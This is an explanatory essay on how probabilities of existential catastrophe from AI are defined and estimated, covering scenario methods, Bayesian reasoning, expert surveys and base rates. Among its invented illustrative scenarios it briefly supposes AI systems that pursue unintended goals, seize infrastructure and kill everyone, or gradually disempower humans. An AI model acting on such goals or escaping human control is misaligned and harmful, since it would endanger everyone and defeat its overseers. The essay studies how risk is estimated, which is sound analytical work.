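# Evaluating claims of existential risk from AI under deep uncertainty

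## What an existential-risk claim says, and what deep uncertainty means

An existential-risk claim states how likely a hazard is to cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. One example is "There is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100." A hazard is a possible source of harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A global catastrophe is very severe worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. People make existential-risk claims about nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 such claims, covering 13 kinds of hazard. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can check the 10% estimate by counting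 past cases.

The sentence is also incomplete. To test it, or to compare it with someone else's 3%, a reader needs to know which outcomes the speaker counts as existential catastrophes, when the period it covers begins, and what the speaker assumes governments and AI companies will do during that period. The reader also needs to know whether "10% chance" is a frequency or a degree of confidence, and whether the number came from a model, a survey, a record of accidents or a hunch. Two speakers can differ on any of these points without noticing, because they use the same words.

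### Which event

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) argues that even extinction needs careful definition. Humanity will eventually die out, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count. Greaves also holds that the end of *Homo sapiens* does not matter in itself if intelligent and sentient successors take its place, and therefore defines the relevant event as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This wording affects estimates of AI risk far more than estimates of asteroid risk. If sentient AI systems replaced humans and lived good lives, someone using Greaves's definition could deny that this was an existential catastrophe, while someone who means the death of all humans would have to call it one.

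Other existential outcomes leave people alive. In an unrecoverable collapse, a war or a pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose control of their future for good, either to AI systems or to a regime that nobody can remove. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list permanent disempowerment, an unremovable totalitarian regime and extinction as the existential outcomes that AI might lead to. They use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery.

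Most writers cover all these outcomes with a single phrase about lost potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves objects that the phrase is ambiguous. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, then a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys no potential at all, because the best future is still possible. She prefers to speak of expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, with immediate and painless extinction as the yardstick:

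V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

Here V is the expected value before the event, V(C) the expected value given the event, and V(X) the expected value given immediate extinction. The fraction α is a matter of choice, and Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. Suppose V is 100 and V(X) is 0. If the dictatorship is worth 5 while it lasts, and there is a 1% chance of escape to a future worth 100, the expected value falls to about 6 and the event qualifies at either threshold. A milder form of disempowerment that leaves humanity with a future worth 30 qualifies only at the 50% threshold.

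Greaves's definition handles the dictatorship well, but to apply it, an analyst has to know how good various futures would be. Greaves points out that people dispute even whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live will say it would be, but someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering might disagree.

Two people can therefore report different probabilities of existential catastrophe while agreeing on how likely each outcome is. In an invented example, two analysts both give 2% to extinction through AI by 2100, 1% to an unrecoverable collapse, and 7% to permanent disempowerment with humans still alive. The analyst who uses "existential catastrophe" for extinction alone reports 2%, and the one who uses the wider definition reports 10%. The fivefold difference comes entirely from how they define the term. A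 third analyst who gives 10% to extinction and nothing to the other two outcomes would also report 10%, despite having very different beliefs about what might happen.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Nuclear engineers ran into a similar muddle in the 1970s, when people argued about reactor safety with several meanings of "risk" in play. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each row of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set:

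R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Under this definition, the two analysts above have the same table but add up different rows. The rows must not overlap, or the analyst counts the same event twice.

A description of a risk that leaves out the probabilities describes only a hazard. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone, but a person crossing it in a rowboat runs a great risk and a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth* a small one, because the ship has better safeguards. Similarly, an argument that a very capable AI system could do terrible damage establishes a hazard, and estimating the probability of that damage requires further argument about safeguards.

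Kaplan and Garrick also reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people and the certain death of 8,000 people have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They propose a curve instead. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. If existential catastrophes are ranked as the most damaging, the 10% claim gives the height of this curve at one point near its far end. It doesn't tell a reader how likely lesser disasters are.

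The most awkward problem with any such table is that it may omit scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975, objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so every real list must be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that no unlisted scenario had yet occurred in all the years of reactor operation. This is sensible for a fleet of similar plants with a long record. It helps much less with AI, because many of the claims concern systems more capable than any now in use. Those systems have no operating record, so the "other" row could hold a large part of the total probability.

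### Frequencies and degrees of belief

People have argued for about two centuries over two meanings of "probability". A frequency is the share of repeated trials that come out a certain way. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick accept both ideas and use frequencies to set the scale for beliefs. If you are about to draw a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is your confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century many times, so the 10% has to be a degree of belief, even if it is based partly on frequencies of other events.

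On a third possible reading, a probability describes a real feature of the world, which is there whether or not anybody knows about it. Greaves allows that President Kennedy may have been estimating such a feature of the political situation when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But it is hard to say which theory of politics or society supplies such chances. Greaves leans towards evidential probability, the degree to which a given body of evidence supports a proposition.

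Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is relative to what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. But they also hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical figures. Philosophers call this kind of view the uniqueness hypothesis, and Greaves leaves open whether it is true. If it is, informed people who continue to disagree about AI must have different evidence, or some of them must be reasoning badly; otherwise, both camps could be reasonable even with the same evidence.

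Whatever number a person starts with, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence should make. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a drawer holds nine fair dice and one loaded to land on six half the time. You take out a die at random, so the prior odds that it is loaded are 1 to 9. You throw it and get a six. A loaded die does this with probability 1/2 and a fair one with probability 1/6, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. After a second six with the same die, they are 9 to 9, a probability of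 50%.

Someone who starts at 10% for AI catastrophe has the same prior odds and can do the same calculation. But the number of dice in the drawer and the bias of the loaded die were known. With AI, people have to judge both the starting odds and how much more likely a worrying experimental result would be in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. Beard and colleagues add that in most of science the starting point hardly matters, because plentiful evidence eventually outweighs it. Evidence about existential catastrophe is sparse, so the prior keeps most of its influence.

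### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

The dice also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, as in the next throw of a die you know to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing which die you took from the drawer. More throws will settle which die it is, but they will never tell you how the next throw will land. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, draw the same distinction for AI hiring tools, and recommend that assessors show their ignorance openly. An assessor might give a range of 25% to 50% in place of a flat 40%, and add whether the knowledge behind it is strong or weak. (Belief and plausibility, which keep the evidence for a claim apart from the evidence against it, are a more formal way of doing this.)

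A single probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from not knowing the facts. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this by asking what share of 10,000 coin tosses will come up heads. For an ordinary coin, a sensible person would be nearly certain that the share will be close to 50%. For a badly bent coin, they might consider anything from 10% to 90% plausible, yet they could still give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of either coin. An estimate of AI catastrophe resembles the bent coin case, because whether current training methods would give a far more capable system the goals its developers intended is mostly an unanswered question of fact and only slightly a matter of chance.

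In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. This is a much narrower use of "risk" than Kaplan and Garrick's. People can measure risk by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from statistics, as with fires. No one knows whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers thousands of buildings can turn the losses into a steady cost. What people now call Knightian uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that it belongs to no group of similar cases.

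Knight did not quite think that uncertainty of this kind rules out giving a number. One example in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* is an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Another knows only that both colours are present, so if he has to bet on red, he can do no better than treat the chances as even. Knight conceded that for a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Kaplan and Garrick go further and argue that a shortage of data is exactly when one needs probability. This is a good argument against dismissing every estimate of AI risk as meaningless, but it doesn't make the second man's 50% as well founded as the first man's 75%. Knight also thought, however, that an intelligent person rarely treats a decision as wholly isolated, because others of similar size will come along. He made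 an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake, and a decision that risks existential catastrophe would do so for everyone.

Deep uncertainty is a broader notion than Knight's, which concerned missing probabilities. In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how the main causes are related, the probabilities to put into the model, and the value of the possible outcomes.

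On this scale, an asteroid impact is close to Knight's measurable risk. Researchers can assume that impacts have a regular underlying frequency, estimate the typical interval between them from the historical record, and convert that into an annual probability. The physics is not in serious dispute. But researchers cannot tell from the record whether the survivors of a very large impact would rebuild, so it is more deeply uncertain whether such an impact would lead to existential catastrophe.

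A reactor accident falls in the middle. Engineers know how the plant works and have failure records for many of its parts, so they can estimate how likely accidents are even when they are rarer than any seen so far. But the failure rates are uncertain. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study complained mainly about the uncertainty of its risk curves.

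An AI catastrophe meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty. There is no agreed causal model of how one would happen. Grey and Segerie describe routes through deliberate misuse, through systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and through a gradual loss of human control as institutions come to depend on AI. No record of past cases establishes the probability of any of these. People also disagree about values, as the example of sentient successors showed. Deep uncertainty does not imply that the risk is high or low. It reflects what decision-makers do not know or agree on, and research or agreement could reduce it.

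### Assumed policies and the period

An estimate of this kind can change the risk it describes. As Beard and colleagues point out, people who take a threat seriously may work harder to prevent it. Suppose governments respond to an estimate of 10% by imposing strict controls on AI, and the century ends without a catastrophe. We couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether the estimate was right for the policies in force when it was published or was always too high.

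The usual remedy is to assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing the risk about as much as they do at the time of the assessment. Beard and colleagues suspect that this generally overstates future risk, because it leaves out new technology and new forms of governance. They allow that it could also understate the risk, since economic development may make global systems more fragile. Lempert and colleagues note that the long-term future will unavoidably depend on decisions made by the people living in it, so a forecast to 2100 that drops the assumption must also predict several decades of politics. "10% if present policies continue" is a clearer claim than "10%", and two people who differ only in their hopes for regulation could both accept it.

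A simpler mistake is to compare risks over different periods without converting them. If the risk is the same every year, at a rate r, the risk over n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, and a risk of 1% a year to about 63%. So "1% a year" is a much higher estimate than "10% this century", although the number is smaller. A claim made at the end of 2026 about the years to 2100 covers 74 years, and 10% over that time is about 0.14% a year, or one in 700.

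Beard and colleagues report two estimates from versions of the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our position in its history. One is a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, and the other is a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. At a constant rate, 2.5% over 5,100 years is about 0.05% per century, so the second estimate is about 400 times the first over the same period, although the reported percentages differ only by a factor of eight.

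The constant rate is an assumption, and a doubtful one for AI. If most of the danger falls in the years when far more capable systems first come into use, the yearly risk will rise and then perhaps fall, so no single annual figure can represent the 10%.

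## Tonn and Stiefel's comparison of methods, and what later reviews found

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, complained that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of human extinction high without basing their estimates on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods that might do better. Four were traditional: asking a person for an overall estimate, a "whole-evidence" Bayesian calculation, evidential reasoning (which scores the support for and against a claim separately) and Bayesian networks (which link events by conditional probabilities). The other three, which they called innovative, were influence models built from scans of existing knowledge, estimates anchored in extinction scenarios, and computer models of possible worlds.

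All seven methods were meant to estimate the risk of extinction, so anyone using them for AI who also worries about permanent disempowerment has to estimate that risk separately.

### A considered guess and a sum over threats

In holistic elicitation, one person thinks about everything they know that bears on extinction and names a probability. Tonn and Stiefel, quoted by Beard and colleagues, write that the assessor reaches it "through informed reflection and contemplation". This takes little time, and the assessor can use evidence that fits no model. But other people can't see which evidence mattered, so they don't know how much to change the estimate if a piece of it turns out to be wrong.

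They also may not know what the number was for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, discuss the 10% chance of extinction by the end of the century in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change. Stern used the figure to help set a discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts for arriving later. One reason to discount later benefits is that nobody may be alive to enjoy them. Rowe and Beard say he chose the highest figure he thought defensible because most of his readers wanted a higher discount rate, and they warn against reusing such a figure as a prediction. An AI researcher who tells an interviewer that the chance of extinction is 10% has also made a holistic estimate, unless they can show how they worked it out.

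The whole-evidence Bayesian approach requires the assessor to show more of the working. As Beard and colleagues describe it, the assessor divides the risk into threats that do not overlap, and estimates how likely each one is to occur and how likely it is to cause extinction if it does. The total is:

P(E) = P(T₁) × P(E | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(E | T₂) + …

Here E is extinction, T₁ and T₂ are threats, and P(E | T₁) is the probability of extinction given T₁. Someone who disagrees about one threat can change its term without changing the others.

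Rowe and Beard trace two of the inputs that Tonn and Stiefel used. The 4% annual chance of a pandemic comes from a count of about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years, and the 1 in 50,000 annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption comes from the geological record. Over a century, these figures imply about four pandemics and a 0.2% chance of an eruption. If one influenza pandemic in a million would cause extinction, and one super-eruption in a thousand, pandemics would contribute about 4 in a million to the risk for the century and eruptions 2 in a million. If one super-eruption in a hundred would cause extinction, eruptions would contribute 20 in a million and become the larger threat. The frequencies come from the historical and geological records, but I made up the chances of extinction, and a real assessor would also have to get them from another source.

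For AI, there is no record from which to estimate even the frequencies. AI is also hard to separate from other threats. If a military AI system started a nuclear war that killed everyone, the assessor would have to count the deaths under AI or under nuclear war, but not both. Beard and colleagues point out that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a wider collapse that spreads the damage, and a failure to respond, and AI could contribute to any of these. Tonn and Stiefel calculated a total extinction risk, but Beard and colleagues left it out of their review because it was clearly intended as an illustration.

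### Estimates anchored in scenarios

Another way to improve on a guess is to start from scenarios of how extinction might happen. As Beard and colleagues describe this method, the assessor imagines one extinction scenario and judges how representative it is, both of all possible futures and of those in which humanity dies out. The assessor repeats this with new scenarios until they cover all, or at least a large part, of the ways extinction could happen, and then estimates what proportion of all futures end in extinction.

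The arithmetic is simple. Call the whole set of imagined scenarios S. If S makes up a share P(S) of all futures, and a share P(S | E) of the futures that end in extinction, then:

P(E) = P(S) / P(S | E)

Suppose Ana uses this method to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. She imagines an AI system that pursues goals its developers never intended, takes control of vital infrastructure and kills everyone. She estimates that this happens in 2% of all futures. She also imagines terrorists using AI to design a pathogen that nobody survives, and gives that 0.5%. She thinks these scenarios cover 80% of the ways AI could cause extinction, so her estimate is 2.5% divided by 0.8, or about 3.1%.

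Ben agrees with Ana about both scenarios. He has also read about gradual loss of control, and imagines governments and companies handing farming, energy and defence over to AI systems until people can neither feed themselves nor take back control. He gives this 3%. He adds 1% for a war that AI command systems escalate until there are no survivors. His four scenarios total 6.5% of all futures. Like Ana, he thinks he has covered 80% of the possibilities, so his estimate is about 8.1%.

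Ana and Ben agree on everything they have both considered. If Ben is right, Ana's scenarios cover only 31% of the futures in which AI causes extinction, and her figure of 80% was badly wrong. But she couldn't have discovered this by examining her own scenarios more carefully. The missing share corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios, and Ana has no operating record from which to estimate it.

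The method does help reveal contradictions. Suppose Ana had said that the system with unintended goals, to which she gave 2% of all futures, accounts for half of all AI extinction futures. The total for AI extinction would then have to be 4%. If she had also said that the pathogen, to which she gave 0.5%, accounts for a quarter, the total would have to be 2%. She would then know that at least one of her judgements needed to change.

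A longer list of scenarios isn't always better. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Ben may have given too much weight to scenarios he had just read about. Asking only for stories of extinction could also raise the estimate, so it would be sensible to ask for as many stories in which people keep AI under control.

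There is some evidence that scenarios change experts' answers. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could happen. Manheim told them about other natural events that could be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and asked them to consider what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. Manheim both argued with the specialists and asked for scenarios, so it is hard to know which changed their minds, or whether their later answers were more accurate. But an AI researcher who dismisses extinction as impossible might also answer differently after spending an hour on how it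 could happen.

### Maps of influences and models of possible worlds

Rowe and Beard explain that in influence modelling from an environmental scan, the assessor builds a simple causal model of extinction with several components, then searches existing knowledge for "leads" that affect those components. The method doesn't aim to produce a number. Tonn and Stiefel had published a scan of this kind in 2012, on the factors that threaten species with extinction.

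A scan for AI might start with a model of three components: how capable AI systems are, how much control institutions have given them, and how quickly people could notice and shut down a dangerous system. Leads for the third component would include a law requiring shutdown tests, or evidence that companies cut testing short when a rival is about to release a product. The finished diagram might contain a loop in which more capable systems take over more work, which brings in more money to pay for still more capable systems. A regulator could use this diagram to decide where to intervene. But it shows only which components affect which others, so it gives no reason to prefer a risk estimate of 10% to one of 0.1%.

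Possible-worlds modelling is much more ambitious. A computer follows many different paths into the future, multiplies the probabilities along each one, and adds the results for all the paths that end in extinction. Tonn and Stiefel call this computationally intensive. A model with ten events, each of which either happens or doesn't, has 1,024 possible combinations, and a model with thirty has over a billion.

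Getting the probabilities is harder than computing with them. If the probability of each event depends on everything that came before it, a model with ten events needs 1,023 probabilities. With thirty events it needs about a billion, which no panel could supply, so the modeller has to assume that most of the events don't affect one another. This is a dangerous assumption for AI. Competition between companies, for example, could make it more likely that somebody builds a very capable system early and also that nobody tests it properly. A model that treats these as unrelated could greatly understate how likely they are to happen together.

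### Nine criteria and one panel

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by nine criteria. Two are how much work a method requires from the people giving the probabilities and how much it takes to set up and update. Another two are whether a method can model the extinction event itself and whether it can use scientific estimates of the events that contribute to it. The remaining five are transparency of inputs and outputs, acceptability to academics, credibility and usefulness to policymakers, ease of explanation to non-experts, and accuracy in other contexts.

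According to Rowe and Beard, Tonn and Stiefel found that every method had strengths and weaknesses, and they gave no overall ranking. They recommended combining the methods instead. Scans and scenarios would identify the causes, and a Bayesian network could turn these into probabilities. A panel of experts would then study the results of every method before giving holistic estimates.

The procedure therefore ends with the same kind of judgement as holistic elicitation. It is still an improvement, because other people can see what the panel read and ask why its members departed from it. But no rule determines how much weight the panel should give each method. A panel that received 3% from one method and 8% from another could defend any figure in between, and perhaps some outside that range. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) later used lower and upper probabilities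 of extinction over 1,000 years, and asked under what conditions humanity should act on them.

### What researchers had actually used

Beard and colleagues turned from available methods to published estimates. They give the size of their review as 67 claims in the paper's highlights but 66 sources in the main text, and the numbering in the notes ends at 66. The figure of 66 is better supported, but it overstates the number of separate studies, because a single 2008 survey takes up five of the numbers. Rowe and Beard's earlier list has the same problem. By my count it has 32 entries, ten of which come from one report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *Global Challenges* (2015).

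About 45% of the sources, including all of those on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Rowe and Beard's appendix lists four estimates for AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got theirs from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with varied backgrounds in AI, of whom 170 replied, and Katja Grace and colleagues got answers from 352 machine learning researchers. The fourth estimate was Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0–10% over 100 years. Their sources included the Oxford survey and a blog post with its comments, so the four estimates were not independent of one another. The 2020 review adds a fault tree for AI, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a failure, but this also relied partly on opinion.

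Beard and colleagues then rated ten groups of methods on four criteria, each on a scale from Very Low to High. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. The uncertainty criterion covers whether a method lets people state their confidence, avoids hiding or compounding errors, and helps people overcome bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use the method. Utility is how much the results help with policy and communication. An asterisk marks ratings they were less confident in.

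| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large existing models, such as climate models | High | High | Very Low | High |
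| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning and discussion, such as Delphi | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

In Beard and colleagues' table, surveys and fault trees are the only methods that anyone had applied specifically to AI. Both have a Low rating for uncertainty. Adapting a large model scores best on everything except accessibility, but it requires a suitable existing model. Climate scientists have global climate models, which they can push towards extreme outcomes. Nobody has an equivalent model of how society and advanced AI will develop together, so the method's High ratings are of little use for estimating AI risk.

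### Should one panel see every result?

Beard and colleagues reject Tonn and Stiefel's single panel. They fear that it would make quite different perspectives more alike, lose insights and introduce bias, and that the extra work would discourage researchers from doing the underlying studies. They think researchers should choose whichever method suits their purpose. Rowe and Beard had earlier worried that a panel might use a result for a purpose it wasn't produced for, as could easily happen with Stern's 10%. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, also calls for the field to diversify its approaches and assumptions.

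A panel might not homogenise its members' views. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds during its tournament on existential risk, although it offered them money for persuading others. This is only indirect evidence, because those participants were arguing about forecasts, whereas Tonn and Stiefel's panel would be comparing the results of different methods. Beard and colleagues themselves cite research in which discussion drove people towards extreme positions. They also recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers after reading an anonymous summary of everyone else's. If sharing information is harmless in the Delphi technique, the objection to Tonn and Stiefel's panel has to be about mixing methods.

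With AI, the more serious danger is that the panel would count the same opinions several times. Suppose its members received the Oxford survey, Pamlin and Armstrong's range, and a fault tree with probabilities from some of the people in the survey. They might take agreement among the three as confirmation, even though much of it came from the same few people. Keeping the methods apart, as Beard and colleagues prefer, would not remove the problem, because readers would still compare the published numbers. A panel could at least trace where each input came from. It could also publish each method's result separately and record its members' estimates before and after they saw the others, so that readers could see any homogenising effect.

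### How much the ratings are worth

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noticed that the methods in the table that did well on quality did badly on accessibility. In a summary of his 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he treats rigour, uncertainty and utility as measures of the quality of the results, and accessibility as a measure of how difficult a method is to use.

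This is easy to check by giving one point for Very Low, two for Low, three for Medium and four for High, with half points for mixed ratings. The three highly accessible methods get between 3 and 6 points for quality, and those with Medium accessibility get 7 or 8. Structured questioning gets 9.5, Bayesian networks get 10.5, and adapting a large model, the hardest method, gets 12. The one exception is surveys that give some people more weight, which are hard to run but get only 6.5.

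In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that rigour trades off against accessibility, but argue that the field could easily improve on both. In their original paper, they note that most people can learn to estimate their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours of basic training and free tools, yet few people who publish existential-risk estimates report having done this. They add that writing down one's assumptions takes little effort and may even make it easier to reach a judgement. So a researcher without the resources for a Bayesian network can still produce a holistic estimate of AI risk that is much better than an unexplained figure such as 10%.

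Both sides of this exchange largely accept the ratings, although Beard and colleagues call their framework "informal". Beard and colleagues mention that some evaluators rated weighted surveys slightly more favourably than the final table does, so several people seem to have done the rating. The table therefore combines expert opinions about methods. This makes Baum's pattern harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have found that difficult methods produce better results or may only have expected them to.

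The ratings changed a lot in two years, which is the clearest reason to treat them with caution. Extrapolation from data was rated High for rigour in Rowe and Beard's 2018 version and Low in 2020. One person's opinion went from High to Very Low for handling uncertainty. The classical approach, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, was rated High on both criteria in 2018, but in 2020 weighted surveys as a group were rated Low/Medium for rigour and Low for handling uncertainty.

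New definitions and categories explain some of this. In 2018, a method got credit for producing a useful answer when little was known, which suits personal opinion very well. By 2020, the criterion put more emphasis on measuring uncertainty and correcting bias. But the change in extrapolation's rating is hard to attribute to new evidence about how badly it can go wrong. To criticise the method, the 2020 paper cites two estimates of the risk that laboratory research starts a pandemic. They came from the same simple model and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, but both were already in the 2018 appendix.

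Other ratings have firmer support. Beard and colleagues cite a proof that every fault tree has a corresponding Bayesian network, and a study that found Bayesian networks far better at handling events that depend on each other. That is a good reason to rate the networks higher when the necessary probabilities are available. Several studies found weighted surveys more accurate than simple averages, but the evaluators marked them down because nobody can test experts on their record of predicting extinctions. The argument is reasonable, but how far it should lower the rating is a matter of opinion.

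Tonn and Stiefel's criterion of accuracy in other contexts would allow a partial test of the methods. Researchers could apply several of them to questions about AI that will be settled within a few years, such as whether a particular kind of accident occurs, and score the answers. A method that did well could still be wrong about extinction, but poor results would be a strong reason to distrust it. Without such tests, the grades are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an estimate of AI risk. Beard and colleagues stress that people can apply any of the methods well or badly. A survey that uses a representative sample of AI researchers and fully reports their disagreement could easily be more informative than a Bayesian network filled with one modeller's guesses.

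## What past events can and cannot show about an unprecedented catastrophe

Nobody can count past existential catastrophes, but the years without one are still evidence. Suppose a hazard strikes at a constant rate of r times a year. The chance that it does not strike in T years is:

P(no event in T years) = exp(−rT)

If r were high, a long record with no event would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of containing no event. Setting exp(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/T.

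*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, so the bound on its rate of extinction is 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, so the bound on r for them is 0.75 a year. That is an annual probability of 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%, which rules out almost nothing. Someone who believed in 2022 that chatbots had a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe every year could attribute the four years without one to luck, because at that level of risk the chance of four such years was 13%.

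The probability that the true rate lies below 3/T depends on the prior as well as the record, so the bound alone does not establish that it is 95%. The bound also gives no reason to prefer any particular rate below 3/T.

People who want a single figure often use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred in s out of n trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the chance of extinction next year is about 1 in 200,000 after 200,000 years without it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 6 after four years without one. By the same reasoning, if an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). The table applies this formula to the 74 years from the end of 2026 to 2100, using these two periods and a third that begins with the first general-purpose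 electronic computers.

| Record with no existential catastrophe | Years | 95% bound on annual probability | Laplace's rule, next year | Laplace's rule, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Electronic computers | 80 | 3.7% | 1 in 82 | 48% |
| Widely used chatbots | 4 | 53% | 1 in 6 | 94% |

The 94% is not a reason for alarm, because it comes mostly from Laplace's rule and hardly at all from anything that has happened with AI. The rule assumes that before the first trial, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before chatbots had been in use for a year, it would therefore have given a 50% chance that they would cause a catastrophe in that first year. Four years without a catastrophe are too few to outweigh such an odd assumption.

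### Which record to use

The three records end in the same year and contain the same number of catastrophes, yet the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 ranges from 0.04% to 94%. The estimates differ only because of the reference class, the set of cases that someone has chosen as comparable. AI did not exist for nearly all of the 200,000-year record, so humanity's survival over that period does not show that it will probably survive AI. The four-year record covers the right technology, but it is too short to be much use, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

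A sceptic could choose a different reference class, such as new technologies that people feared would destroy the world, none of which has done so. Someone more worried could choose human species that met a more capable competitor, several of which probably died out because of our ancestors. Each class resembles AI in some way. Calculating the base rate is easy once someone has chosen a class, but counting cases does not show which resemblance matters. An analyst could average over several classes, but would then have to choose the weights.

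An insurer faces a milder version of this problem. It can classify a house by age, building materials or distance from a fire station, then check which classification best predicts fires. For existential catastrophe from AI, no class of past events includes both examples of the outcome and a case that closely resembles AI.

### How likely natural extinction is

For natural hazards, the long record is much more informative. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the exponential formula to test which annual extinction rates are compatible with humanity's 200,000 years of survival. They compared each rate with a very low one of 1 in 100 million. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, survival would have been a tenth as likely as at the very low rate. At 1 in 14,000, it would have been a millionth as likely, so they treat rates above that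 as almost certainly wrong. When they start the record with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the upper bound at which survival is a tenth as likely falls to 1 in 870,000.

This method needs no list of hazards. An asteroid impact and a natural danger that nobody has thought of would both have ended the record, so the bound covers both. The method therefore avoids the difficulty that Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios creates for AI.

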